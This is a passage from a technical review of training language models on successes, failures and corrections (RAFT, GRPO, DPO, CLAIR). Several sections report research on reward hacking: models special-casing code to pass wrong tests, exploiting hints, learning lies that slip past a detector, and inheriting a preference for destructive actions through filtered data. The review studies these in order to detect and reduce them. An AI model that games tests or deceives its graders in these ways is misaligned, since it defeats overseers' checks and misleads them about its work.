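| Failures only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 43.3 |
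| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 56.7 |

The model trained only on incorrect answers came within a point of GRPO at one try and beat it at 16 and 256 tries. Success-only training helped at one try, but on MATH the resulting model did worse than the untrained one at four or more tries. Consistent with these results, entropy fell quickly with success-only training and stayed near its original level with failure-only training, with GRPO in between.

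The MATH results are more reliable than the AIME results. AIME has only 30 questions, so the difference between scores of 53.3 and 50.0 is one question. The comparison with GRPO and PPO is also imperfect, because Zhu and colleagues used a KL penalty for those two methods but not for the one-sided runs.

Zhu and colleagues explain the result token by token. Training on a failure lowers the probability of the sampled token and raises the probabilities of the alternatives in proportion to their existing values, which preserves the model's other options. This is true for a single answer, as the table for the equation shows. But since the average updates are the same, the difference in diversity must come from how noise builds up over many steps, or from details such as clipping. Zhu and colleagues also note that failure-only training stops once the model no longer makes mistakes, and this is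 probably the more important reason for the difference.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports this view. It concludes that most updates with normal sampling budgets are overtraining if the goal is to widen the range of problems the model can solve at all.

### Where failure-only training breaks down

Zhu and colleagues found that training only on failures for hundreds of steps makes the model worse. Weighted REINFORCE didn't have this problem, so even a small weight on successes may be enough to keep training stable.

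*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on when failures are useful. It repeated the experiment with two models, on maths and on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that both models were very bad at. The baseline was DAPO, the variant of GRPO that replaces unanimous groups.

| Model and test | Before training | Both (DAPO) | Successes only | Failures only |
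|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

On maths, training on only successes or only failures worked almost as well as training on both. On the puzzles, the models learned nothing from failures alone, while success-only training achieved more than half of DAPO's gain. This is unsurprising, because at a success rate of 1.5%, failures supply only 1.5% of the expected update. Failure-only training kept Qwen's entropy high on the puzzles too, but the extra variety didn't lead to correct answers there.

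The shares don't explain why training on both halves together did so much better than training on successes alone. Failures should become more useful as the models improve at the puzzles, which might explain part of the gap.

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained three models. Failure-only training matched DAPO's pass@32 only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment. On a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, training on only successes or only failures reduced performance. That model was good at maths, so a low success rate can't explain the drop.

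Training Qwen3-8B-Base only on successes taught it to guess answers without working through the problem. Training it only on failures kept moving probability away from likely tokens until the model produced garbled characters.

Giving failures more weight than successes worked better than training on either alone. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues got their best validation results when successes had half the weight of failures. Weighted REINFORCE also beat DAPO on all three models, by 0.8 to 1.2 points on average over five benchmarks.

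Success-only training has a clearer advantage when answers vary in quality and aren't simply right or wrong. *EAPO* (2026) compared the methods on open-ended questions, where a judge model scored the success-only model 0.783 and the failure-only model 0.544. The success-only model scored lower on two measures of similarity to reference answers, which the paper interprets as copying the style of a narrow set of good answers.

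### Which failures teach the most

Failures can also help when they come from another model. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), Cheng, Lu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on its own answers together with three stored answers per problem from a stronger model. They varied how many of the three were wrong. Average accuracy was 43.5% with none wrong, 44.6% with one, 43.2% with two and 42.5% with all three. Each added failure replaced a success, so the later decline may come more from losing good examples than from any harm done by the bad ones.

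*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that near misses, meaning plausible but incorrect answers, are much more effective negative examples than other wrong answers. During one critical phase of training, an additional negative example improved accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one. A near miss differs from a good answer mainly at the mistake, while an obviously bad answer differs in many ways, most of which have little to do with the mistakes the model still makes.

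Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, produced near misses deliberately. They trained a separate model to write solutions with convincing reasoning and a wrong final answer. They then used these solutions as the rejected answers in DPO, on models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The averages below are over seven benchmarks. (The published averages are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.)

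| Model | Reinforcement learning only | DPO with ordinary failures | DPO with plausible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Training on ordinary failures made all three models worse. Training on plausible failures improved all three, but by less than a point, and producing those failures required training a second model and a reward model. The ordinary failures contained mostly logical errors, while the plausible ones more often relied on a false fact or the wrong theorem.

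Selecting failures too narrowly can make training less effective. In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026), choosing high-quality successes and random failures gave the best average accuracy, 19.3%, compared with 17.5% when both were random. Limiting the failures to one level of quality did worse than choosing everything at random. The paper attributes this to a model needing to train on the full range of its mistakes. Near misses may be more useful individually, but a training set with only one type of failure leaves the others uncorrected.

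### The case for discarding failures

One argument for RAFT is that training only on successes is more stable. Training can raise the probability of a good answer only to 1, but it can lower the log-probability of a bad one without limit. The lost probability moves to other answers, which aren't always better, as the garbled text from Qwen3-8B-Base shows. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, even plain RAFT beat REINFORCE on the Llama model.

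RAFT also runs on ordinary fine-tuning code, without a second network for the baseline or a reference model. It computes gradients only for the answers it keeps, so at a success rate of 25% it skips three quarters of the gradient computation, although the model still has to generate every answer.

Discarding failures also avoids blaming harmless tokens. GRPO gives every token in a failed answer the same negative advantage, so if a 40-line solution goes wrong on line 38, the 37 good lines before it are penalized along with the mistake. Similar lines in successful answers offset this penalty, but only on average. Xiong and colleagues suggest that labelling a whole answer as bad because of its final result may be too coarse. Success-only training, in turn, rewards every token in a passing answer, including any bad steps.

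Failures sometimes contain text that should be kept out of training entirely. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, trained a small model on passwords that appeared only in examples teaching it not to produce them. In one set-up, the model still guessed the passwords 13% more often than chance. If a failure includes a leaked password or a security flaw, deleting the failure is safer than penalising it.

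RAFT's loss of diversity may also be partly fixable without training on failures. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) keeps the training objective the same but samples more varied solutions for the model to learn from. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that concentrating probability helps on easy prompts, but that entropy needs to be preserved on prompts at the edge of the model's ability.

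### Errors that remain in the successes

Success-only training reduces a bad habit only if the habit makes answers less likely to pass. By Bayes' rule,

odds of the habit among kept answers = odds before filtering × (pass rate with the habit / pass rate without it)

If a habit halves the pass rate, each round of filtering halves the odds that an answer shows it, assuming the model learns to match the kept answers exactly. If the habit lowers the pass rate only from 60% to 57%, those odds fall by 5% per round and take about 14 rounds to halve. A habit that doesn't affect the grade, such as a rude tone in a maths solution, stays as common as before.

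If a habit makes answers more likely to pass, filtering makes it more common. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of its attempts and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Cheats then make up 68% of the answers that RAFT keeps.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, measured the damage this can do. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths and coding problems whose prompts contained a disguised hint, and stopped before the model relied on the hint almost completely. They then fine-tuned the model on answers that had passed, choosing them at random or with a detector called GRIFT. GRIFT computes the gradient each answer would produce, sorts the gradients into two clusters, and labels each cluster as cheating or honest after a strong model inspects 16 answers from it. The table gives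 the percentage of test problems that the model answered correctly even when the hint was wrong.

| Training | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30.5 | 19.6 |
| Fine-tuned on random passing answers | 32.0 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on passing answers chosen by GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 48.4 | 36.5 |

Fine-tuning on code answers that had all passed made the model worse at programming. Choosing those answers with GRIFT made it better, but it was still far worse than a model that had never had access to the hints.

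Lucky guesses cause a similar problem even without a hint. On multiple-choice logic questions, a model can pick the right option for the wrong reasons. Training on randomly selected passing answers raised accuracy on these questions from 45.6% to 48.3%, while training on answers chosen by GRIFT raised it to 53.5%.

GRPO rewards the same undeserved passes, so training on failures as well wouldn't remove these errors. It would help more with occasional mistakes on problems that the model usually solves. At a success rate of 95%, the expected update is 0.05D for rejection sampling and more than four times as large, 0.22D, for GRPO with a large group.

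## A model that learned to cheat from data with every cheat removed

A filter that checks only the final answer keeps any bad habit that sometimes leads to a good answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner sampled answers from a model using a prompt that encouraged hacking, then removed every answer that hacked. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining answers without that prompt, and it hacked more often than before.

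### How the experiment worked

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner had GPT-4o-mini write short Python functions. Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave the answer for 10, 20 and 0 as 20. To pass every test, the model had to special-case its solution by writing code that recognised that particular input and returned the wrong answer. The researchers counted this as a hack.

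1. Give the model each problem with a system prompt that tells it to pass the tests even if it has to special-case its solution. With this prompt, 28% of its answers were hacks.
2. Sample ten answers to each problem, have a judge model label the hacks, and keep one honest answer at random if there is one.
3. Check the remaining answers by hand. This turned up two or three hacks that the judge had missed, and left 146 honest answers.
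4. Fine-tune the model on these answers with the system prompt removed.

Each answer contained written reasoning followed by code, and the model trained on both. The team then tested it on new problems from the same collection, with and without the system prompt. They also varied the data, the training prompt and the model.

| Model | Training answers | System prompt in training | Hacking after training |
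|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Honest | Kept | Lower than before |
| GPT-4o-mini | Honest | Removed | Significantly higher than before |
| GPT-4o-mini | Hacks | Kept | Slightly higher than with honest answers and no prompt |
| GPT-4o-mini | Hacks | Removed | Highest of the four |
| GPT-4o | Honest, from GPT-4o-mini | Removed | Higher than before |
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 | Honest, from GPT-4o-mini | Removed | Lower than before |

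The first two rows use the same honest answers, so neither the answers nor the choice of problems can explain the difference by itself, and removing the prompt must matter. Every model the team tried hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it, even the two GPT-4.1 models, which already had high hacking rates before training.

The comparison with training on hacks is less striking than it looks. As a reader commenting on the post pointed out, keeping the system prompt gives the model a reason for the hacks, so it may learn to follow instructions rather than to hack in general. Training on hacks without the prompt is the fairer comparison, and it produced more hacking than training on honest answers did.

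The 146 answers were short and were checked by hand, so it is unlikely that any hacks slipped through, as another reader suspected. The team had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model reasoned and then picked one of two programs, so no judge was needed to tell a hack from an honest choice.

### Reasoning about the tests

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner think the reasoning in the honest answers taught the model to cheat. The model mentioned the test cases in half of these answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In the problem about the smallest number, it spotted the bad test, considered adding a special condition to get around it, and then wrote a correct function. The filter kept this answer because the code was honest. Most of the data was less suspicious. The team picked ten answers at random and judged seven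 innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

An invented example shows how training on honest answers could raise the hacking rate. Suppose a model hacks 45% of the time after reasoning about the tests and 2.5% of the time otherwise. The system prompt makes it reason about the tests in 60% of its answers, which gives the observed hacking rate of 28%. Out of 100 answers, the filter keeps 33 that reason about the tests and 39 that don't, so 46% of the training data contains such reasoning. The table shows what happens if the model learns to reason about the tests that often, but its chances of hacking with and without such reasoning stay the same.

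| Training | Reasoning about tests, before | Reasoning about tests, after | Hacks, before | Hacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt kept | 60% | 46% | 28% | 22% |
| Prompt removed | 10% | 46% | 7% | 22% |
| Prompt removed, for a model that already focuses on tests | 90% | 46% | 41% | 22% |

The same data lowers hacking in the first and third rows and raises it in the second, as in the experiment. In reality, the honest code should also make hacking less likely after either kind of reasoning. In the second row, that effect would have to cut hacking by more than two thirds to cancel the increase. It might do so with enough training, but the post doesn't report results from longer runs.

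If this explanation is right, training on the code alone should remove most of the effect, as should rewriting the reasoning to leave out the tests. Readers suggested both experiments and the team agreed they would be valuable, but no known study has run either on this data. One of the researchers predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other models.

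The lower figure for GPT-4o-mini allows for subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text that has no visible connection to the trait. This happens mainly when both models start from the same base model. GPT-4o-mini's answers also affected the other models, so subliminal learning is unlikely to be the only cause. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, where subliminal learning may have added to it.

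Turner thinks the result supports his older argument that reward reinforces the computations that led to an answer and not just the answer. One reader objected that this treats two claims as one. Training on written reasoning clearly makes that reasoning more likely. But a model could learn to write the same words through a different internal computation, and the experiment doesn't test whether it does.

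### Which problems survive the filter

A reader proposed a different explanation, based on which problems remain after filtering. On problems where hacking is unnatural, talking about it without doing it may be about as close as the model gets. If the filter mostly removes answers to problems where hacking is natural, the remaining data could push the model towards hacking overall.

This explanation predicts a smaller effect if each problem contributes exactly one honest answer. The reader proposed removing from both the training and test sets the problems that the model almost always hacks, then sampling answers to each remaining problem until one was honest. They gave an 80% chance that this would at least halve the effect on other models. They also expected a large drop if the filter were extended to remove answers that stated an intention to pass the tests.

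The team replied that they had already selected at most one answer per problem, which greatly changes the mix of problems. If a filter keeps every honest answer out of ten, a problem that the model hacks 10% of the time contributes nine answers on average, and one that it hacks 90% of the time contributes one. With at most one answer per problem, the first almost always contributes an answer and the second does 65% of the time. The effect appeared anyway, so it doesn't require heavy selection of problems.

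But this is only part of the proposed test. Problems on which all ten answers were hacks still dropped out, and the team didn't compare the size of the effect with and without the limit of one answer. The effect could have been twice as large without the limit, as the reader predicted.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) report related evidence from AI agents in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to prefer deleting things. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as generating reports, and the researchers removed every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it. After training on the rest, a fresh copy of the original model chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, up from 1.2%. A control model whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions did so on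 6.9%. The results varied widely between three training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%.

The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the controls'. In one run, only 22 of the 60 task prompts had any plans left. Dang and colleagues point out that the set of surviving prompts could itself carry the bias, which checking each plan separately would never reveal. Students tended to show more bias when the filter had removed more plans, but the pattern wasn't statistically significant. With models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the plans and the bias still carried over, so heavy filtering isn't necessary for the effect there. An additional check by a judge model removed only one plan out of 1,200 and didn't reduce the effect. The team could not find what in the remaining plans carried the bias.

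### What the missing hacks would have added

In the invented example, reasoning about the tests precedes 27 of the 28 hacks but only 33 of the 72 honest answers, so the 100 unfiltered answers contain good evidence against it. If GRPO trained on all 100 as one group, each honest answer would get an advantage of +0.62 and each hack −1.60. The advantages would sum to −22.7 for the answers that reason about the tests and +22.7 for the others. After filtering, fine-tuning gives every remaining answer the same positive weight, and the remaining data has no evidence that reasoning about the tests often ends in a hack.

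The lack of hacks can't fully explain why the model learned to cheat, because its hacking fell when the team trained it on hack-free data and kept the system prompt. With the prompt kept, the answers are on-policy, so training only on the successes still implicitly compares them with the failures. The model reasons about the tests in 46% of the honest answers, compared with 60% of all its answers with that prompt, so training makes this reasoning less common. Without the prompt, the model rarely reasons this way, so training on the same answers makes it more common, because the model is imitating a version of itself that was told to hack.

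One interpretation is that the filter removed the explicit contrast between honest answers and hacks, and changing the prompt removed the implicit one. To test this, someone could repeat the training without the system prompt, keep the hacks as negative examples, and see whether the model still learns to reason about the tests.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack, since it requires developers to sample with a prompt that encourages misbehaviour and then train without that prompt. They worry more broadly that any training that makes a model think more about hacking could increase hacking, however well the grader detects hacks. Wong and colleagues' coding experiments had a similar gap, because their filter removed successful hacks but kept correct answers that also overwrote the tests.

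### Reversing the change of prompts

Changing the prompt in the other direction can reduce misbehaviour. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) sample answers with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, score them as usual, and train on them with a more permissive prompt. The prompt may be "be honest to the user" when the model writes an answer and "lie to the user" when it is trained on that answer. The model learns to behave well even when the prompt allows misbehaviour. Recontextualization also includes sampling with a neutral prompt and training with a permissive one.

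The researchers first tried recontextualization on tasks with a scoring rule that is easy to game, such as counting keywords. They sampled 50 answers from GPT-4.1-mini, kept the highest-scoring one, and fine-tuned on it. When they used the same prompt for sampling and training, the model learned to game the scoring, whether the prompt was neutral, encouraged gaming or discouraged it. Recontextualization, which changes the prompt between sampling and training, reduced gaming to below its original level. A general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than naming the specific trick, so developers may not need to predict exactly how a model will cheat. The method also reduced special-casing in a programming task with one wrong test per problem.

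In the third task, the researchers trained a reward model on labels that gave 2 points to a lie that a lie detector missed, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie the detector caught. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B against that reward model. With a detector that caught 70% of lies and missed the rest at random, a lie would earn −0.1 points on average, so the model gains by lying only if it learns which lies the detector misses. Standard training led to more deception than recontextualization did, but with neutral instructions, recontextualization did not bring deception below its level before training.

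With a detector that caught 95% of lies, standard training did slightly better.

| Training with the 95% detector | Deceptive answers | Training reward | Reward if deceptive answers count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Standard | 4.4% | 1.97 | 1.90 |
| Recontextualized, from neutral to "lie" | 6.0% | 1.81 | 1.71 |

The difference of 1.6 points in deception is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance, but the lower reward suggests that recontextualization has a real drawback. Recontextualized answers are off-policy, because the model didn't write them in response to the prompt it trains on. When the grader is already good, that may slow learning with little benefit.

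Recontextualization can also make a model worse at following instructions, since most of the training answers are honest even though the prompts contain instructions to lie. The researchers found small declines in instruction following, but no consistent loss of general knowledge. The trained models were also less likely to misbehave when asked to, which could hinder developers who want to find loopholes in a training task. The benefits might fade over longer training, though the researchers hadn't seen this happen.

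Inoculation prompting, which also asks for misbehaviour during training, can have a different side effect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models learned from insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. They seemed well behaved in ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt had a similar framing. Recontextualization should be less prone to this, because it pairs permissive prompts with answers the model wrote under stricter ones. In tests of the method, the improvement over standard training was largest when the prompt encouraged misbehaviour.

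If reasoning carries over as Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner believe, recontextualization has a weakness. A model that hacks despite an instruction not to may write that it knows hacking is forbidden and will do it anyway. If the grader rewards that answer, training reinforces the defiant reasoning along with the hack. A researcher who studies how prompts shape a model's reasoning raised this possibility in a discussion of the method, but noted that recontextualization has had positive effects so far. Another commenter replied that this could explain why inoculation prompting might do better when the model also samples its answers with the permissive prompt.

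## Corrections paired with the original mistakes in DPO

In DPO, an overseer who corrects a mistake can keep the original as the rejected answer in a pair. The correction then creates contrast instead of erasing it. The contrast should be clearest when the correction changes only the mistake, but training on two nearly identical answers can make both less likely, including the corrected one.

### Revisions by a stronger model

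D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their version of this method CLAIR, for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions. The model answers a prompt, and a stronger model revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. In one pair, Llama-3-8B-Instruct counted two Paris restaurants in a table that listed three. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number but also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so not every difference between the two answers was a correction.

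The researchers compared CLAIR with three other ways of building pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better of two answers from Llama. In the second, the pairs were existing answers from other models, and about 80% of the preferred ones came from models weaker than Llama. In the third, the rejected answer came from Llama, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred one without seeing Llama's.

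They trained Llama on each dataset with DPO, with SFT on the preferred answers alone, and with two losses of their own, called Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). APO-zero is meant to raise the preferred answer's probability and lower the rejected one's. APO-down is meant to lower both probabilities, but the rejected answer's by more, for cases where the model already writes better answers than the preferred ones.

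The table shows how similar the answers in each pair were and how much each kind of training improved accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Overlap is the percentage of all tokens in the pair that appear in both answers. The gains are in percentage points on the August 2024 version of the test, averaged over 18 checkpoints.

| Pairs | Overlap | Characters to edit | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | SFT |
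|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.1 | 1,108 | +2.8 | +4.4 | −3.6 | +0.9 |
| Two answers from Llama | 39.1 | 1,258 | +2.7 | +2.2 | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| Answers from other models | 18.1 | 1,203 | +2.9 | +1.3 | +3.5 | +0.4 |
| Llama's answer and a fresh one from GPT-4 Turbo | 24.4 | 1,607 | −4.4 | −12.0 | +0.2 | +2.7 |

CLAIR and the last dataset make the most useful comparison, because in both Llama wrote the rejected answers and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred ones. The preferred answers in CLAIR are revisions of Llama's, while those in the last dataset were written fresh. The fresh answers worked better when the model only imitated the preferred answers. When it also trained against Llama's original answers, the revisions worked far better, and the fresh answers made the model worse with either DPO or APO-zero. The advantage of revisions therefore depends on including the original answers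 in training.

The largest gain was 7.65 points, with CLAIR and APO-zero on the June version of the test, from Llama's starting score of 41.45%. This closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. However, it came from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on that same test, and the average gain in that run was 2.9 points. DPO on the same pairs lowered June accuracy by 1.7 points on average. Revisions were clearly better than ordinary pairs only with APO-zero.

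*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) instead finds that the quality of the preferred answers matters most, and that increasing the contrast helps largely because it improves those answers. This is hard to reconcile with CLAIR's results, since its preferred answers were the less useful ones to imitate. But D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested only one model, and the revisions were not very small. They overlapped with the originals only slightly more than two separate answers from Llama overlapped with each other.

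### What the original answer adds to the update

DPO's first update is proportional to s(y⁺) − s(y⁻), where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and s is the gradient of an answer's log-probability. In CLAIR, y⁺ is a revision of y⁻, and y⁻ is an ordinary sample from the model, good or bad. The gradients of such samples average to zero, so the first update is on average the same as for imitating the reviser, apart from its size. Subtracting the original's gradient works like a baseline in reinforcement learning, because it removes noise from the text that the two answers share. An answer written from scratch shares little text with the original, so the subtraction adds noise instead.

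This changes if the overseer corrects only failures, because making failures less likely moves the model towards success even without the correction. It also changes later in training, once the model differs from the one that wrote the originals.

APO's losses are simple enough to compare with DPO directly. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the implicit rewards of the two answers, meaning β times the change in their log-probability since training began. Then

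APO-zero loss = −sigmoid(r⁺) + sigmoid(r⁻)

APO-down loss = sigmoid(r⁺) − sigmoid(r⁺ − r⁻)

Both rewards start at zero, where the slope of the sigmoid is ¼. The first APO-zero update is therefore (β/4)(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)), in the same direction as DPO's. The first APO-down update is −(β/4)s(y⁻), which only pushes down the rejected answer. This update averages to zero on CLAIR's pairs, which may be part of why APO-down did so badly there.

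APO-zero differs from DPO later in training because it weights the two answers separately, while DPO always gives them the same weight. If r⁻ has fallen to −3 and r⁺ to −0.5, APO-zero gives the preferred answer about five times the weight of the rejected one, so training mostly pushes r⁺ back up. But if r⁺ has also fallen to −3, both weights are tiny and training raises r⁺ only weakly.

### Corrections from people

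In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected the answers of a model that describes images, changing only the hallucinated parts, such as an object that wasn't in the picture or a wrong number. This gave 1,400 pairs. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. *RLHF-V* also modified DPO so that each corrected token counted five times as much as an unchanged one.

The table gives the percentage of answers with hallucinations on 146 test prompts. Both models trained on corrections were also trained on human-labelled questions about images.

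| Training | Any kind | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Image questions only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Corrections, extra weight on changes | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

About half of the overall improvement came from the image questions, but the corrections accounted for all of the reduction in invented objects. The extra weight made little difference, only two percentage points, or about three answers. A model trained on only 200 corrections hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 pairs that people had ranked but not corrected.

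*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication of CLAIR. Annotators marked passages they disliked in 277 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and said why. The same model, rather than a stronger one, then rewrote those passages one at a time. Each rewrite formed a pair with the version before it. The ratings below are Elo scores, which summarise head-to-head comparisons between the trained models' answers.

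| Training | Rated by people | Rated by a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on the final rewrites | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two separate answers, ranked by people | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first rewritten passage | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| One-passage edits, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| One-passage edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

Imitating the rewrites did not improve the model, but training it on the rewrites paired with the originals gave large gains. The model had already been fine-tuned on the rewrites before it trained on these pairs, so the gains came from adding contrast to imitation. Marking passages and ranking the two answers took annotators only 9% longer than ranking alone. The differences between the last three rows are too small to be meaningful.

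CH-Wang and colleagues tried several losses and used validation data to choose the best one for each kind of pair. APO-down, which had failed with CLAIR, was best for every kind of edit. This fits APO-down's intended use, because a model already fine-tuned on its own rewrites may have little left to gain from imitating them. Ordinary DPO on the one-passage edits could make the model degenerate completely.

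Users also correct answers for their own purposes, for instance when they edit a draft email. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) simulated such users in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, using a language model with hidden style preferences. Thorough users edited a draft to satisfy all of their preferences, while partial users edited it to satisfy only some. The table shows how much a thorough user still had to edit after training, relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

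| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

SFT trains the model to copy whatever the user left unfixed, so it gained little from partial edits. DPO did better with those, but with thorough edits to summaries it did worse than no training. Adding an SFT term to DPO's loss gave the best result in the table in that case, but didn't help with emails. Models trained with DPO, with or without the extra term, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues cut off the repeated text before measuring.

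### Why a corrected answer can become less likely

A small DPO step changes the log-probabilities of the two answers by approximately

change for y⁺ = c·(‖s⁺‖² − s⁺·s⁻)

change for y⁻ = c·(s⁺·s⁻ − ‖s⁻‖²)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the two gradients and c is a positive constant. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the equivalent formula for probabilities. The gap between the answers grows by c·‖s⁺ − s⁻‖², which is never negative. But the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever s⁺·s⁻ is larger than ‖s⁺‖². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be the longer one.

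Suppose an answer has 201 words and only the last one is wrong. The overseer changes only that word. The gradients for the 200 shared words cancel, so DPO doesn't train on them directly. But all the words depend on the same parameters, so fixing the last word also slightly shifts the probabilities of the others. The table shows what happens if the log-probability of each shared word falls by 0.005.

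| Part of the answer | Corrected answer | Original answer |
|---|---|---|
| 200 shared words | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Last word | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Whole answer | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The gap has grown by 2, so the loss falls, even though the corrected answer is 39% less likely than before. The model is now less likely to write those 200 words, but more likely to finish correctly if it does.

In real models, the fall may be less even across tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of it to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single DPO step also raised the probability of lightly reworded versions of the preferred answer. Similarly, when the rejected answer is a lightly edited version of the preferred one, lowering its probability should also lower the preferred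 answer's.

### Where the lost probability goes

If the preferred answer becomes less likely, another answer must become more likely, and it can be the opposite of what the overseer wanted. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed this with one-word answers in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They used DPO to train models to say whether they agreed with a statement, each time on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred word's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

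| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred word | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and Yes after a space |

The fall in the last row is the largest, but it does no harm because the probability moved to other ways of writing the same word. When the two words meant nearly the same thing, some of the probability moved to words with the opposite meaning.

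An invented example shows how this can happen. A language model summarises the text so far as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and compares it with a vector for each possible next token. A better match gives that token a higher logit. Training on a pair moves the summary in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the preferred token, No, is (1, 1) and the rejected token, Never, is (2, 0), that difference is (−1, 1). The table shows the effect of moving the summary by exactly that amount.

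| Word | Vector | Starting probability | Change in logit | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Never | (2, 0) | 0.1 | −2 | 0.005 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | 0.3 | +2 | 0.78 |

In this example, the first number represents disagreement. Never has more of it than No, so subtracting Never's vector from No's gives a vector that points towards agreement. The example holds the word vectors fixed. Training them as well pushes No's probability up directly, so it falls only if the effect in the table is stronger.

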